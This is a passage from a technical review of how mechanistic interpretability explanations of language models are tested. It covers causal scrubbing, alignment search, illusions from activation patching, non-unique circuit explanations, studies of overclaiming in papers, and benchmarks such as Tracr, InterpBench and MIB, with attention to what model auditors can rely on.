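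The method rotates both activations, takes the coordinates for $V$ from the source and the rest from the base, and rotates the result back. Gradient descent adjusts $R$, but not the network, to make the outputs agree with the algorithm's as often as possible. In the original version, the researcher had to choose the number of coordinates by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns this number too, and applied it to the language model Alpaca.

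*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced the method, reported perfect matches for two variables, one recording whether two things were equal and the other whether one word entails another (as "dog" entails "animal"). But the part of the network matched to entailment could be split into parts that represented the identities of the words, so even a perfect score didn't show that the network stores entailment as a single variable. A learned match also needs testing on pairs that weren't used to learn it, and a flexible search can succeed for the wrong reasons, as the next section explains.

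### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation at once. The explanation must specify which parts of the model matter and what each represents. The procedure works backwards from the output, replacing each activation with its value on another input, chosen at random from those the explanation treats as equivalent. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives an example: if a component supposedly detects even numbers, its activation on one even number should work as well as its activation on another. Parts the explanation leaves out get their values from any input, chosen at random. If the explanation is right, these replacements should preserve the model's performance.

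*Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that scrubbing intervenes on every connection in the network, but within the circuit swaps only between inputs that agree on the relevant variable. If the explanation is correct, little should therefore change. Interchange interventions also include swaps that should change the answer, so they can catch some errors that scrubbing misses. Redwood Research concedes, for example, that scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data.

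Still, scrubbing has been hard to pass. Redwood Research tried it on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. Two partial versions of the explanation preserved 88% and 84% of the performance, while the full, more specific version preserved 72%. Redwood also tested the standard account of induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence (having seen "A B" earlier, the model predicts "B" after the next "A"). The simplest version preserved only 35% in a two-layer model. Letting information flow through more pathways raised this to 86%, or 89% according to the more detailed *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*. A scrubbing score is only meaningful alongside the explanation's level of detail, because a vaguer explanation permits fewer replacements, and one that declared everything important would score 100% without explaining anything.

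Variengien, who helped discover the Mary circuit, later applied causal scrubbing to it. The circuit preserved about 50% of the logit difference when all MLP blocks were left unrestricted, and 22% with tighter limits on the permitted paths. Results varied widely between sentences, but the averages over 100 sentences are precise enough to show a large drop from 87%.

Variengien says the drop occurred because resampling did more damage here than averaging, and because scrubbing tests paths while the original test covered only components. In the original test, a head in the circuit could still receive correct information through a connection that the explanation left out. Variengien concluded that the explanation was worse than its faithfulness score had indicated, but not bad enough to cast serious doubt on the paper's claims. That seems fair, since the circuit may be one of the best short descriptions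 of what GPT-2 small does even if much of the computation runs along paths that nobody can describe briefly.

Few researchers have adopted causal scrubbing, partly because it requires so much computation. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) points out that the number of paths to test grows exponentially, which makes the method impractical for even somewhat complicated explanations. One of the method's creators later suggested that another reason is that it exposes bad explanations. This creator argued that no one has produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, and that researchers should judge their methods by performance on practical tasks. Another commenter replied that explanations of some toy models, including one for modular arithmetic, had held up quite well under scrubbing.

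### Could a random circuit do as well?

A faithfulness score is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces five statistical tests. Each starts from a null hypothesis, which the researcher rejects only if the data would be very unlikely were it true. The paper also measures the mismatch between circuit and model on each sentence before averaging, whereas Wang and colleagues compared two averages, which can hide errors that cancel out.

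| Test | Null hypothesis | Result for the Mary circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40 to 60% of sentences | Rejected (24%), so the circuit fails |
| Independence | With the circuit ablated, the remaining model's scores are unrelated to the full model's | Rejected, so the circuit fails |
| Minimality | Removing any connection in the circuit matters more than removing at least 90% of randomly added connections | Rejected, so the circuit fails |
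| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits | Rejected, so the circuit passes |
| Partial necessity | Ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating a random circuit at most 90% of the time | Rejected, so the circuit passes |

The Mary circuit is clearly better than chance, since it was more faithful than even random circuits containing 90% of the model. But it is far from ideal, and Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its connections with little effect. The circuit had passed Wang and colleagues' minimality test, in which they looked for conditions under which each head made some difference. It failed Shi and colleagues' version because they compared each connection with irrelevant ones.

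Shi and colleagues tested five other circuits. Two came from programs compiled into a network's weights and met all three ideal standards (equivalence, independence and minimality), as they should. A circuit for induction in a two-layer model met independence and minimality. A circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete a range of years with a later year met none of the standards. For a circuit that completes Python documentation, the paper reports a pass on minimality in its main results but a failure in its appendix.

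How strongly a pass supports a circuit depends on the direction of the null hypothesis. In the sufficiency and partial necessity tests, a circuit passes only if there is evidence in its favour. In the other three, the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, so a circuit can pass because the experiment was too small to reveal its faults. Shi and colleagues say they didn't measure how often this happens in the equivalence and independence tests.

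One study concludes that testing partial necessity by knocking out a circuit is not enough, by itself, to establish the circuit's quality. Replacing the whole model's activations with values from a corrupted run did less damage than replacing only the Mary circuit's. The effect disappeared with zero ablation, which sets activations to zero instead.

### Controls

Barez and colleagues recommend comparing both necessity and sufficiency scores with those of random sets of components of the same size. The test should also use inputs that weren't used to choose the components, since the heads with the largest effects in one sample may rank highly partly by chance. It should include behaviours that the components supposedly don't affect, too.

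Huang applied all three controls to GPT-2 small. The task was to complete a repeated sequence of four words. Huang used 100 examples to select the five heads whose ablation reduced performance the most, and another 100 to test them. Huang measured the log-probability of the right word because accuracy was already 99.5% and could hide a loss of confidence.

On the new examples, ablating one of the selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average for random sets of five heads was 0.029. Four of the selected heads were in the first two layers, where damage might disrupt almost any task, so Huang also drew random heads from the same layers, which averaged 0.051. None of 1,000 random sets of either kind matched the selected five.

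The control behaviour was simple addition. GPT-2 small got every sum wrong, so damage to addition could show up only as a lower log-probability for the right answer. Ablating the selected heads hurt copying more than addition, but about 8% of random sets of heads showed at least as large a gap. In a larger run that Huang had committed to in advance, the figure was 27%. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the heads selected by the same procedure passed this test. There is good evidence that the five heads matter for copying in GPT-2 small, but an auditor could not assume that disabling them would leave the model's other abilities intact.

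## Why can an explanation pass its tests and still be wrong?

An explanation can pass its tests and still be wrong because different mechanisms can produce the same test results. Suppose a model contains two components, A and B. Each can detect the repeated name in the Mary sentence, and the model needs only one of them to answer correctly. If a researcher ablates either one alone, the answer stays right because the other still works. The table compares this model with three others that could be mistaken for it.

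| How the model works | Ablate A | Ablate B | Ablate both | Ablate everything except A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both do the job, and either is enough | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| A does the job, and B takes over only if A fails | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Only A does the job | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
| A third component does the job | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |

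A researcher who ablates one component at a time might conclude that neither A nor B matters, since the fourth model would give the same results. A researcher who keeps only A gets perfect faithfulness and might conclude that A is the whole mechanism, as in the third model. Even all four experiments together do not distinguish the first two models. To do that, the researcher would have to check whether B does anything while A is intact. The problem is realistic because GPT-2 small has backup heads that behave like B in the second model.

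Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, distinguish validation, which shows what changed when researchers intervened, from identification, which shows why that change singles out the proposed mechanism. Identification always depends on assumptions. For activation patching, Lin and Liu list three: the chosen components include every pathway that matters, patching doesn't activate a pathway that is normally idle, and the metric captures the behaviour in question. A good score can't establish any of these assumptions, because researchers need them to interpret the score.

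### Patching a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch can produce the expected effect through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$f(x) = 0\cdot H_1 + 2\cdot H_2 + 1\cdot H_3, \qquad H_1 = x,\quad H_2 = 0,\quad H_3 = x.$$

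$H_1$ copies the input but has no effect on the output. $H_2$ could affect the output but is always zero. $H_3$ does all the work. Suppose a researcher runs the network on $x=1$ and patches in activations from a run on $x=5$, but only along the direction halfway between $H_1$ and $H_2$. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the patched activations are

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big(v^{\top}h_{\text{source}} - v^{\top}h_{\text{base}}\big)\,v.$$

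The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, as it would if the direction carried the input to the output. But the patch produced this change by converting a difference in $H_1$, which is disconnected from the output, into activity in $H_2$, which is normally dormant. Patching all of $H_1$ and $H_2$ instead sets them to 5 and 0, and the output stays at 1.

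Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search to find a single direction in an MLP layer that seemed to carry the position of the names in the Mary task. But Wang and colleagues had found that this layer contributes very little to the task. *An interpretability illusion for activation patching*, an earlier post about the work, reports that patching the whole layer does not have the effect that patching the direction has. MLP layers are especially prone to this problem because they compute a long list of numbers and then compress it, so many directions in the list have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues expect to find a misleading direction in almost any MLP layer between two components that communicate a feature.

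The same mathematics applies to some methods for editing a model's factual knowledge. An edit can change the model's answer by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact. This may explain why other researchers found that such edits work about equally well whether or not they target the layer where the fact seems to be stored.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and object first to the test for it. Makelov and colleagues split a direction into a part that affects the next layer and a part that doesn't, then check whether patching the first part alone works as well as patching the whole direction. But correct explanations can fail this check. In the toy network, patching along $H_3$ is plainly correct and gives 5, while patching only the part of that direction that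 affects the output gives 1.8. The misleading direction gives 2.6 on the same calculation, so the check makes the correct direction look worse. Makelov and colleagues' code also rescales the part that affects the output to length 1. Both directions then give 5, so the check can't identify the correct one in this network with or without rescaling.

The other objection is that the GPT-2 result was weak. Patching the directions in MLP layers made the model output the predicted name in only 0.0 to 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured the average shift in the logits. Wu, Geiger and colleagues take such low accuracy to mean that no relevant structure was found, and say they routinely see much higher values, such as about 85% for the language model Alpaca on a simple reasoning task.

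This is a good reason to require high interchange intervention accuracy, and a researcher who did so would have rejected these directions. But this requirement doesn't remove the problem, because the patch in the toy network works perfectly. The two sides also agree on more than the titles suggest. Atticus Geiger, who signed the reply, is a co-author of the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). The original paper also reports a direction in the residual stream that carries the same position information and held up when the researchers traced its role in the circuit. The two sides still dispute whether a pathway that a patch can activate counts as part of how the model works. It does for predicting the effects of patches, but not for explaining how the model picks "Mary" in an ordinary sentence.

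### Scores that depend on the ablation

A circuit's faithfulness score can also change while the circuit and the model stay the same. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller et al., 2024) found that these scores are sensitive to small choices in how researchers ablate the rest of the model.

Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0. The circuit contributes 3.0, and one head outside it contributes 1.0 whenever a sentence repeats a name. To test the circuit, a researcher replaces that head's output with its average over a set of sentences. If those sentences have three unrelated names, the head contributes nothing, and the circuit scores 75%. If they repeat a name, the ablation still supplies the head's 1.0, so the circuit scores 100% even though it leaves out that head.

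The differences can be large, as when the Mary circuit dropped from 87% to about 50% or 22% under causal scrubbing. So a faithfulness score describes a circuit together with an ablation method, and two auditors who choose different methods could file different statements about the same model. The score also depends on the prompts. Joshi and colleagues cite Miller and colleagues' work for an example of a circuit that looks good on the test set but is brittle on a different kind of input.

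### Different dictionaries, different features

Sparse autoencoders raise the same question about features. If a feature is a real unit of the model's computation, we might expect autoencoders of different sizes to find it. Leask and colleagues (2025) trained larger and smaller autoencoders on the same model and inserted features from a larger one into a smaller one. According to Lin and Liu, about a third of the larger autoencoder's features were missing from the smaller one. Many features of larger autoencoders could also be broken down into combinations of features from smaller ones.

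Lin and Liu conclude that researchers shouldn't attribute behaviour to individual features, because a dictionary may be an arbitrary choice among many. The missing features alone don't support such a strong conclusion, since a small dictionary has to leave some out. The decomposition result is more troubling, because a feature that looks basic in one dictionary can be a combination of features in another.

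Joshi and colleagues give the mathematical reason. An autoencoder has an encoder $r$, which turns activations $x$ into features, and a decoder $q$, which turns them back. Training reduces the error $\lVert x - q(r(x))\rVert^2$. But for any reversible way $a$ of mixing the features,

$$\big\lVert x - (q\circ a)\big((a^{-1}\circ r)(x)\big)\big\rVert^2 = \lVert x - q(r(x))\rVert^2,$$

because the decoder undoes whatever mixing the encoder does. If one solution has a feature for speech and another for music, a second solution with two blends of speech and music reconstructs the activations equally well. Sparse autoencoders also have to use few features at a time, which excludes many blends, but this doesn't guarantee that only one solution remains.

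More varied data can help a method tell concepts apart. If the sentiment of a text always changes with its topic, no method can separate the two from the data alone. Joshi and colleagues point to a type of autoencoder trained on pairs of texts that differ in various concepts. If the concepts vary enough across pairs, the autoencoder provably recovers them, though not their order or scale. An auditor could then ask whether the training data varied enough, which is a more specific question than whether the features look sensible.

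### Counting the explanations of one small network

Maxime Méloux and three colleagues tested how many explanations can satisfy the same criteria. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, they trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or by checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second". The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

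They first searched for circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then counted the possible interpretations of each circuit, meaning the ways of assigning a logical operation to every neuron that were consistent with the neurons' activations. Each circuit had 535.8 interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

They also started with an algorithm and searched for it in the network. They tested only two algorithms and found 159 places where one or the other fitted with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Each algorithm had some of these matches, so the network passed the test for both, and the test didn't settle where either one was.

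Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match in the search that began with algorithms. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four operations.

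These counts probably exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. Two circuits count as different even if one only adds a neuron that does little, and the same algorithm in two places counts as two explanations. But the counts also omit some explanations, because Méloux and colleagues left out operations spread over several neurons and, in the larger experiments, skipped circuits that used most of the network. They didn't require circuits to pass the stricter tests from the previous section, such as completeness or a comparison with random circuits. Those tests would probably eliminate many of the 85 circuits, but there is no reason to expect only one to pass.

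The implications for language models are less clear, because nobody can list all their circuits. Méloux and colleagues took one step in that direction by training a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. The earlier dispute over how small networks combine rearrangements suggests the problem also affects real research, since passing the causal tests did little to support the coset account.

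### Can any algorithm match any network?

Distributed alignment search normally uses a rotation to match an algorithm's variable to a network's activations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. In principle, any reversible function $\phi$ could serve as the alignment map:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,\phi(h_{\text{base}}) + D\,\phi(h_{\text{source}})\big],$$

where $D$ again selects the coordinates to swap. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on $\phi$, any algorithm is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

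- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all texts is.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, so no layer discards information about the input.
- At every layer, some activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task, so it gives the same answers as the algorithm on ordinary inputs.

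The proof covers interventions that use values from real inputs, which is how researchers normally run these tests. It works because the map can do the algorithm's computation itself. Since each input produces different activations, a complicated enough map can identify the input and put the value of the algorithm's variable in the right coordinate. After the swap, the map can convert the result into activations that produce the answer the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. Sutter, Minder and colleagues compare this to an extreme form of overfitting.

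The assumptions are fairly mild for language models. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that the second holds almost surely for a transformer with random weights, if its numbers have unlimited precision. The third could fail in theory, but they cite evidence that in practice language models can produce all their possible outputs.

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so they also ran experiments. They used the Mary task on Pythia, a family of language models, with a variable that records which of the two names is repeated. With a flexible non-linear map, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task and don't meet the theorem's last assumption.

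The maps' accuracy was low, however, when the test sentences used names that were absent from training. Testing on new names is therefore a useful control, although it can't prove that a map is right.

The most direct remedy is to restrict the maps. If $\phi$ must be linear, the proof no longer applies and the search for a match can fail, so finding one is informative again. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the most flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model had learned the task, while the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. Sutter, Minder and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to believe that the model stores the relevant information linearly.

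The belief that language models store causal variables linearly is an identification assumption, and it has some support. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a large pretrained language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers had found such cases in small recurrent networks. But if a model stored a variable non-linearly, a linear search could miss it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where in the network each variable is represented.

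Even a linear map can make a model appear to use a property that it doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider two unrelated directions in a model's activations, one that separates inputs by some property and one that changes the output. They prove that if the groups of inputs are far enough apart and each group is compact enough, an invertible linear map can connect the two directions. Swapping the property then changes the output, even though the model doesn't use the property to compute it. They prove a similar result for rotations, under stricter conditions.

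To demonstrate this, they invented a grammatical rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("the man is", "the woman are"). A competent model shouldn't follow this rule, yet they found a feature in a Pythia model that appeared to implement it. Their map rotated the activations and then applied a linear transformation to two of the coordinates, which made it only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

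Nobody would believe in that rule, so the mistake is harmless. Their other main example is more worrying because the explanation is plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and a published benchmark included the hypothesis that language models might do the same. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, but earlier searches using rotations had not found a carry variable in it. With the more flexible map, the researchers found one that changed the answers as predicted. But when they removed the two dimensions it used, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. They could also use the supposed carry signal to shift answers by amounts other than ten.

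The ablation result isn't conclusive, since backup components might have compensated, just as B covers for A. The researchers therefore examined the geometry. In a genuine case, where verbs agree with singular or plural subjects, inputs already lay in the region that produced their normal output, and the direction that separated the inputs also changed the output. In the carry case, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output. Sutter, Yao and colleagues see the directions that Makelov and colleagues found as a special case of the same problem. Standard rotations still seem less likely to produce false matches, since they had only a weak and inconsistent effect when tested on the invented rule. Restricting the maps makes false matches less likely, but a high score from a restricted map still needs other supporting evidence.

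### How strongly do papers word their claims?

Two studies examined whether interpretability papers claim more than their evidence supports. Lin and Liu chose ten well-known papers and checked whether they stated the assumptions behind their causal claims. None had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed them in part, and four didn't state any. Lin and Liu judged that five papers used a validation score in place of an argument about identification. Only two papers clearly separated validation from identification, and both were mainly about how interpretability methods fail.

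Anyone can check that the sections are missing, but their absence doesn't mean that researchers ignored the problem. Wang and colleagues, whose paper is one of the ten, included no such section, but they tested the circuit's completeness and reported where the circuit fell short. One person did all the coding, and the sample was too small and selective to show how common the pattern is.

Lin and Liu then extended the study to 30 papers with two coders, who saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue. Again they found no dedicated section, but an abstract wouldn't contain one. The coders agreed 57% of the time on whether papers disclosed their assumptions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.26. Lin and Liu argue that the papers' lack of clarity explains the low agreement, but unclear coding rules would have the same effect. They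 counted either 19 or 26 papers that substituted a score for an argument, depending on how they resolved disagreements. The extension can show that abstracts rarely mention identification assumptions, but not how often full papers state them, so it adds little to the case for the disclosure rule that Lin and Liu propose.

Joshi and colleagues ran a larger pilot study covering 186 claims from 50 papers. They placed each claim and the method behind it on Pearl's causal ladder, with probing on the lowest rung and activation patching on the middle one. They put claims with words such as "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" on the highest rung, because these words can imply a unique or necessary mechanism.

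| Gap between the wording and the method | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 46.5% |
| One rung | 76 | 41.1% |
| Two rungs | 23 | 12.4% |

Of the 185 scorable claims, 53.5% used wording that allows a stronger reading than the method supports. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so a lack of space doesn't explain it. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, at 64%, compared with 35% for applied work.

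This result depends heavily on the classification. Many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can read the information. Hedged claims, such as "may encode", counted the same as unhedged ones, although few of the claims with a gap were explicitly hedged. Recoding 12 claims whose gap came only from conventional wording lowered the rate to 47.0%. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, did the main annotation under human oversight. Seven language models that classified the claims independently agreed moderately on the size of the gap (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the rate as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy. It measures how easily a reader, such as a regulator who doesn't know the field's conventions, could misunderstand them.

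### Does an auditor need the only explanation?

Some researchers would say that an auditor needs only a useful explanation, not a unique one. Méloux and colleagues describe this pragmatic position without fully endorsing it. In physics, for example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. Wu, Geiger and colleagues defended distributed alignment search partly on the grounds that its explanations still let researchers predict and control a model's behaviour.

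Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one set of tests may not carry over to other conditions. They cite probes that failed on unfamiliar data and edits to a model's knowledge that stopped working when someone rephrased the question. If several explanations pass the tests, some may fail elsewhere, and the tests don't show which.

The physics comparison works only if the rival explanations agree everywhere. The XOR network has four combinations of true and false inputs, and all 45,543 circuit interpretations give the right output for each. But anyone who wants those outputs can run the network. An explanation is most valuable for cases that nobody has tested, and those are the cases where rival explanations are most likely to disagree. Many audits should therefore require more than correct predictions on familiar inputs, though probably none should require a unique explanation.

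How much an auditor needs to rule out depends on the decision. Joshi and colleagues suggest that classifying inputs requires ruling out the least, steering requires knowing which group of dimensions holds a concept, and editing a specific piece of knowledge requires separating it from everything else. An alarm for dangerous requests only has to classify inputs, so it is one of the less demanding uses.

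A developer's claim to have removed a dangerous behaviour needs much more evidence. Suppose that two mechanisms in the model, A and B, can each produce the behaviour, but B responds only to a kind of prompt that the developer never tested. The developer disables A and the behaviour disappears from the tests, but the model can still produce it when given that kind of prompt. The auditor therefore needs evidence that the model has no working B. It doesn't matter whether B is always active or only a backup, since the developer would have to disable it either way.

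## What do the existing interpretability benchmarks measure?

Existing benchmarks measure how well a method recovers a mechanism that researchers built into a model, how well it predicts the effects of interventions on an ordinary model, or how useful it is for a practical task such as steering. Each kind relies on a proxy for ground truth, and its scores can be no more trustworthy than that proxy. The next section covers other benchmarks, which use behaviours that researchers planted in a model.

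### Compiling a program into a transformer

If researchers write the algorithm before they make the network, they know the right explanation in advance. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a working transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose instructions correspond to the parts of a transformer. Some instructions change the value at each position separately, and the compiler turns these into MLP blocks. Others choose which positions to read and average the values there, and these become attention heads.

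One of their programs computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x". An MLP block writes 1 at every "x" and 0 everywhere else. An attention head then attends equally to all positions so far, which averages those numbers. At the end of "x a c x", the result is 2/4. To build the network, the compiler works out which values each step of the program can take, translates each step into a block, assigns the blocks to layers in a workable order and fills in the weights. Every variable gets its own dimensions of the residual stream. In this example, the stream has 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the input, one marks each "x" and one holds the fraction.

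A researcher can run an interpretability method on such a network and compare its answer with the program. Shi and colleagues used two compiled circuits this way to confirm that their statistical tests pass correct explanations. But compiled networks differ greatly from trained ones. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most of their weights and activations are zero, and that their features never have to share dimensions. Trained models seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Lindner and colleagues could force some sharing by compressing the residual stream, but the unused components remain unused. A method could therefore do very well on a compiled network just by finding the few components that do anything.

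### Training a network to hold a known circuit

Gupta and colleagues trained the 86 small transformers in InterpBench to have known circuits and more ordinary weights than compiled networks have. Eighty-five implement simple programs of the kind that Tracr compiles, and one implements a simplified version of the Mary circuit.

The researchers start with the intended circuit $H$ and an untrained network $L$, and assign each variable $V$ in the circuit to some component $\Pi(V)$ of the network. An existing method, interchange intervention training, then makes the same swap in both. It runs each on a base input $b$, gives the variable its value from a source input $s$, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the disagreement:

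$$\mathrm{Loss}\big(\mathrm{Swap}(H,b,s,V),\ \mathrm{Swap}(L,b,s,\Pi(V))\big).$$

This method never touches the components that have no assigned variable, so they can end up doing work that the circuit doesn't describe. Suppose the network should output $3x+2$. The assigned component computes $3x+2$, and two other components each compute $x$, one of which the network adds and the other of which it subtracts. These two cancel out, so the network passes every test, but changing either one alone would change the answer. Gupta and colleagues' stricter version also swaps each unassigned component $U$ and penalises any departure from the correct answer $y_b$:

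$$\mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \mathrm{Swap}(L,b,s,U)\big).$$

A third loss keeps the network accurate when nobody intervenes. For the 16 networks in the main evaluation, training continued until every swap in the validation data gave the right output. Without the stricter loss, components outside the intended circuit still affected the output.

Gupta and colleagues then ran five circuit-discovery methods on those 16 networks. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random connection from the true circuit above a random one from outside it, so guessing scores 0.5. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output. It clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over components, and had the higher score in about 74% of random pairings of the two methods' scores. An earlier comparison, based mostly on circuits that people had worked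 out by hand, found no significant difference between them. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, did poorly. EAP-IG, a variant that averages gradients along a path between two inputs, did about as well as ACDC.

How far these results carry over depends on how realistic the networks are. Their weights are distributed much like those of normally trained networks. When Gupta and colleagues removed the components that ACDC rejected, the networks' accuracy also tracked that of normal networks more closely than the accuracy of Tracr's networks did. But each network is tiny and does only one task. The largest they describe has six layers with four heads each. Zero ablation of components outside the circuit also changes the output. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the intended circuits aren't entirely true, but that it also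 fits the common view that zero ablation is unreliable.

They argue that the benchmark is still useful as a minimum standard, since a method that fails on such simple networks won't succeed on large language models. Their results cast some doubt on this. The gradients in these networks were very small, perhaps because of the demanding training, and this could explain why plain EAP did badly. A method could fail on the benchmark because of how these networks were trained and still work on an ordinary model.

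A method can find the right components without explaining what they do. FIND, which Schwettmann and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests explanation on its own. An automated tool, usually a language model, queries a hidden function with inputs it chooses, then describes what the function does. The researchers built the functions, so they can check the description. The tools often got the general behaviour right but missed exceptions in part of the input range. FIND doesn't test whether a tool can explain a component inside a working model, where one component's output depends on many others. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) presents a benchmark that scores AI agents on their explanations of circuit components in InterpBench's networks.

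### Changing a city's continent but not its language

Other benchmarks use ordinary language models, whose true mechanisms are unknown. They test whether interventions have the effects that a proposed explanation predicts.

RAVEL, which Jing Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether a method can separate one attribute of an entity from its others. For example, a language model can say which country and continent Paris is in and what language people speak there. Suppose a method identifies certain features as the ones for the continent. The researcher copies the values of those features from a run on "Tokyo" into a run on "Paris". The model should now place Paris in Asia but still say that its people speak French. A method can fail by leaving the continent unchanged or by changing other attributes too.

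The attributes are facts about cities, so the correct outputs are undisputed. But the model might not store a city's continent separately. If it infers the continent from the country, for example, no method could change the continent and leave the country alone. A low score would then be due to how the model represents these facts, not to a flaw in the method.

### MIB's circuit track

The most ambitious attempt at a common benchmark so far is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, created to compare methods of different kinds on the same tasks. It has one track for finding circuits and another for finding causal variables. Both use four tasks:

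- indirect object identification (the Mary task)
- addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits
- multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, where the prompt states the answer
- grade-school science questions from a dataset called ARC

The causal-variable track adds RAVEL's cities. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and InterpBench's Mary network, whose circuit is known. The benchmark includes a language model on a task only if the model gets at least 75% of the answers right. Researchers can download the training, validation and public test data, but must upload their results to a leaderboard for scoring on a private test set. For the Mary task, this set has names and objects that don't appear in the public data. Private scoring makes it hard to tune a method to the test questions, but it can't correct a flaw in the metric.

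For the circuit track, researchers submit circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, or a ranking of components from which the benchmark makes them. It then ablates everything outside each circuit by replacing it with values from a counterfactual input that has a different answer. If $m$ is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the counterfactual answer, the faithfulness of a circuit $C_k$ that contains a fraction $k$ of the model $N$ is

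$$f(C_k) = \frac{m(C_k)-m(\emptyset)}{m(N)-m(\emptyset)},$$

where $\emptyset$ is the empty circuit, in which every component has its counterfactual value. Suppose $m$ is 4 for the full model and −4 for the empty circuit. A circuit with $m=2$ then scores $6/8 = 0.75$. A circuit that had no preference between the two names would still score 0.5, whereas its sufficiency, as the report defined it earlier, would be 0.

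Two metrics combine the scores across sizes:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1-f(C_k)\big|\,dk.$$

A higher integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better, as is a lower integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), which is 0 if every circuit behaves exactly like the full model. The two metrics can give opposite rankings. If $f$ were 1.5 at every size, CPR would be 1.5, better than the 1 a perfect copy of the model would get, but CMD would be 0.5, worse than the copy's 0. CPR is useful for finding components that promote the right answer, but CMD is the better metric for an auditor who wants to know how the model behaves.

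*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports private-test results for MIB's baselines and for new methods from a competition. For Gemma on the Mary task, one version of EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. CPR can't differ from 1 by more than CMD, so the two scores must describe different sets of circuits made by the same method. Presumably one set kept only the components that favour the right answer, and the other also kept those that work against it.

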